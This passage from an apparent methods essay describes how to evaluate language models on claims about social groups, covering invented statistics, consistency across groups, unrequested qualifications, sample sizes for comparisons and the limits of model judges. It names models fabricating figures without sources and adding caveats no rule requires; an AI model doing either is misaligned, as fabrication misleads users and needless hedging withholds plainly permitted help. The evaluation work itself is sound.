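- **Invented figures.** The model receives a question for which researchers have found no good data. They count the replies that contain a number without a real source.
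- **Consistency.** The model answers matching questions about different groups, with equally good evidence for each. Researchers compare how often it generalizes, hedges or refuses.
- **Overuse.** The model describes a religious custom, writes a character's dialogue or answers a question about discrimination. Researchers count the replies with qualifications that the rule doesn't require.

Results on how often a model uses figures should appear alongside results on how often it invents them, because a model could do well on the first measure by making figures up and on the second by avoiding numbers altogether.

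The comparison between groups needs many replies. If a model hedges about half the time, and researchers collect n replies about each of two groups, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

A comparison with 100 replies per group can reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 400 replies per group. The replies should come from many different questions, because 400 answers to one question about immigrants would show only how the model handles that question.

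Using a model as the judge makes such numbers practical to collect, but the judge might share the weakness it is supposed to detect. The models that Peters and colleagues surveyed were less sensitive than laypeople to the difference between a generic and a past-tense statement. A judge with the same weakness could accept "women prefer working with people" as a fair report of the engineering survey. *SpecEval* tests whether a company's models meet its rules when its own models are the judges, which is a sensible minimum standard but wouldn't reveal a blind spot shared by the judge and the model being judged. People should label a random sample of the replies, including many pairs that differ only in "prefer" and "preferred", and researchers should report how often the judge agreed with them on those pairs.
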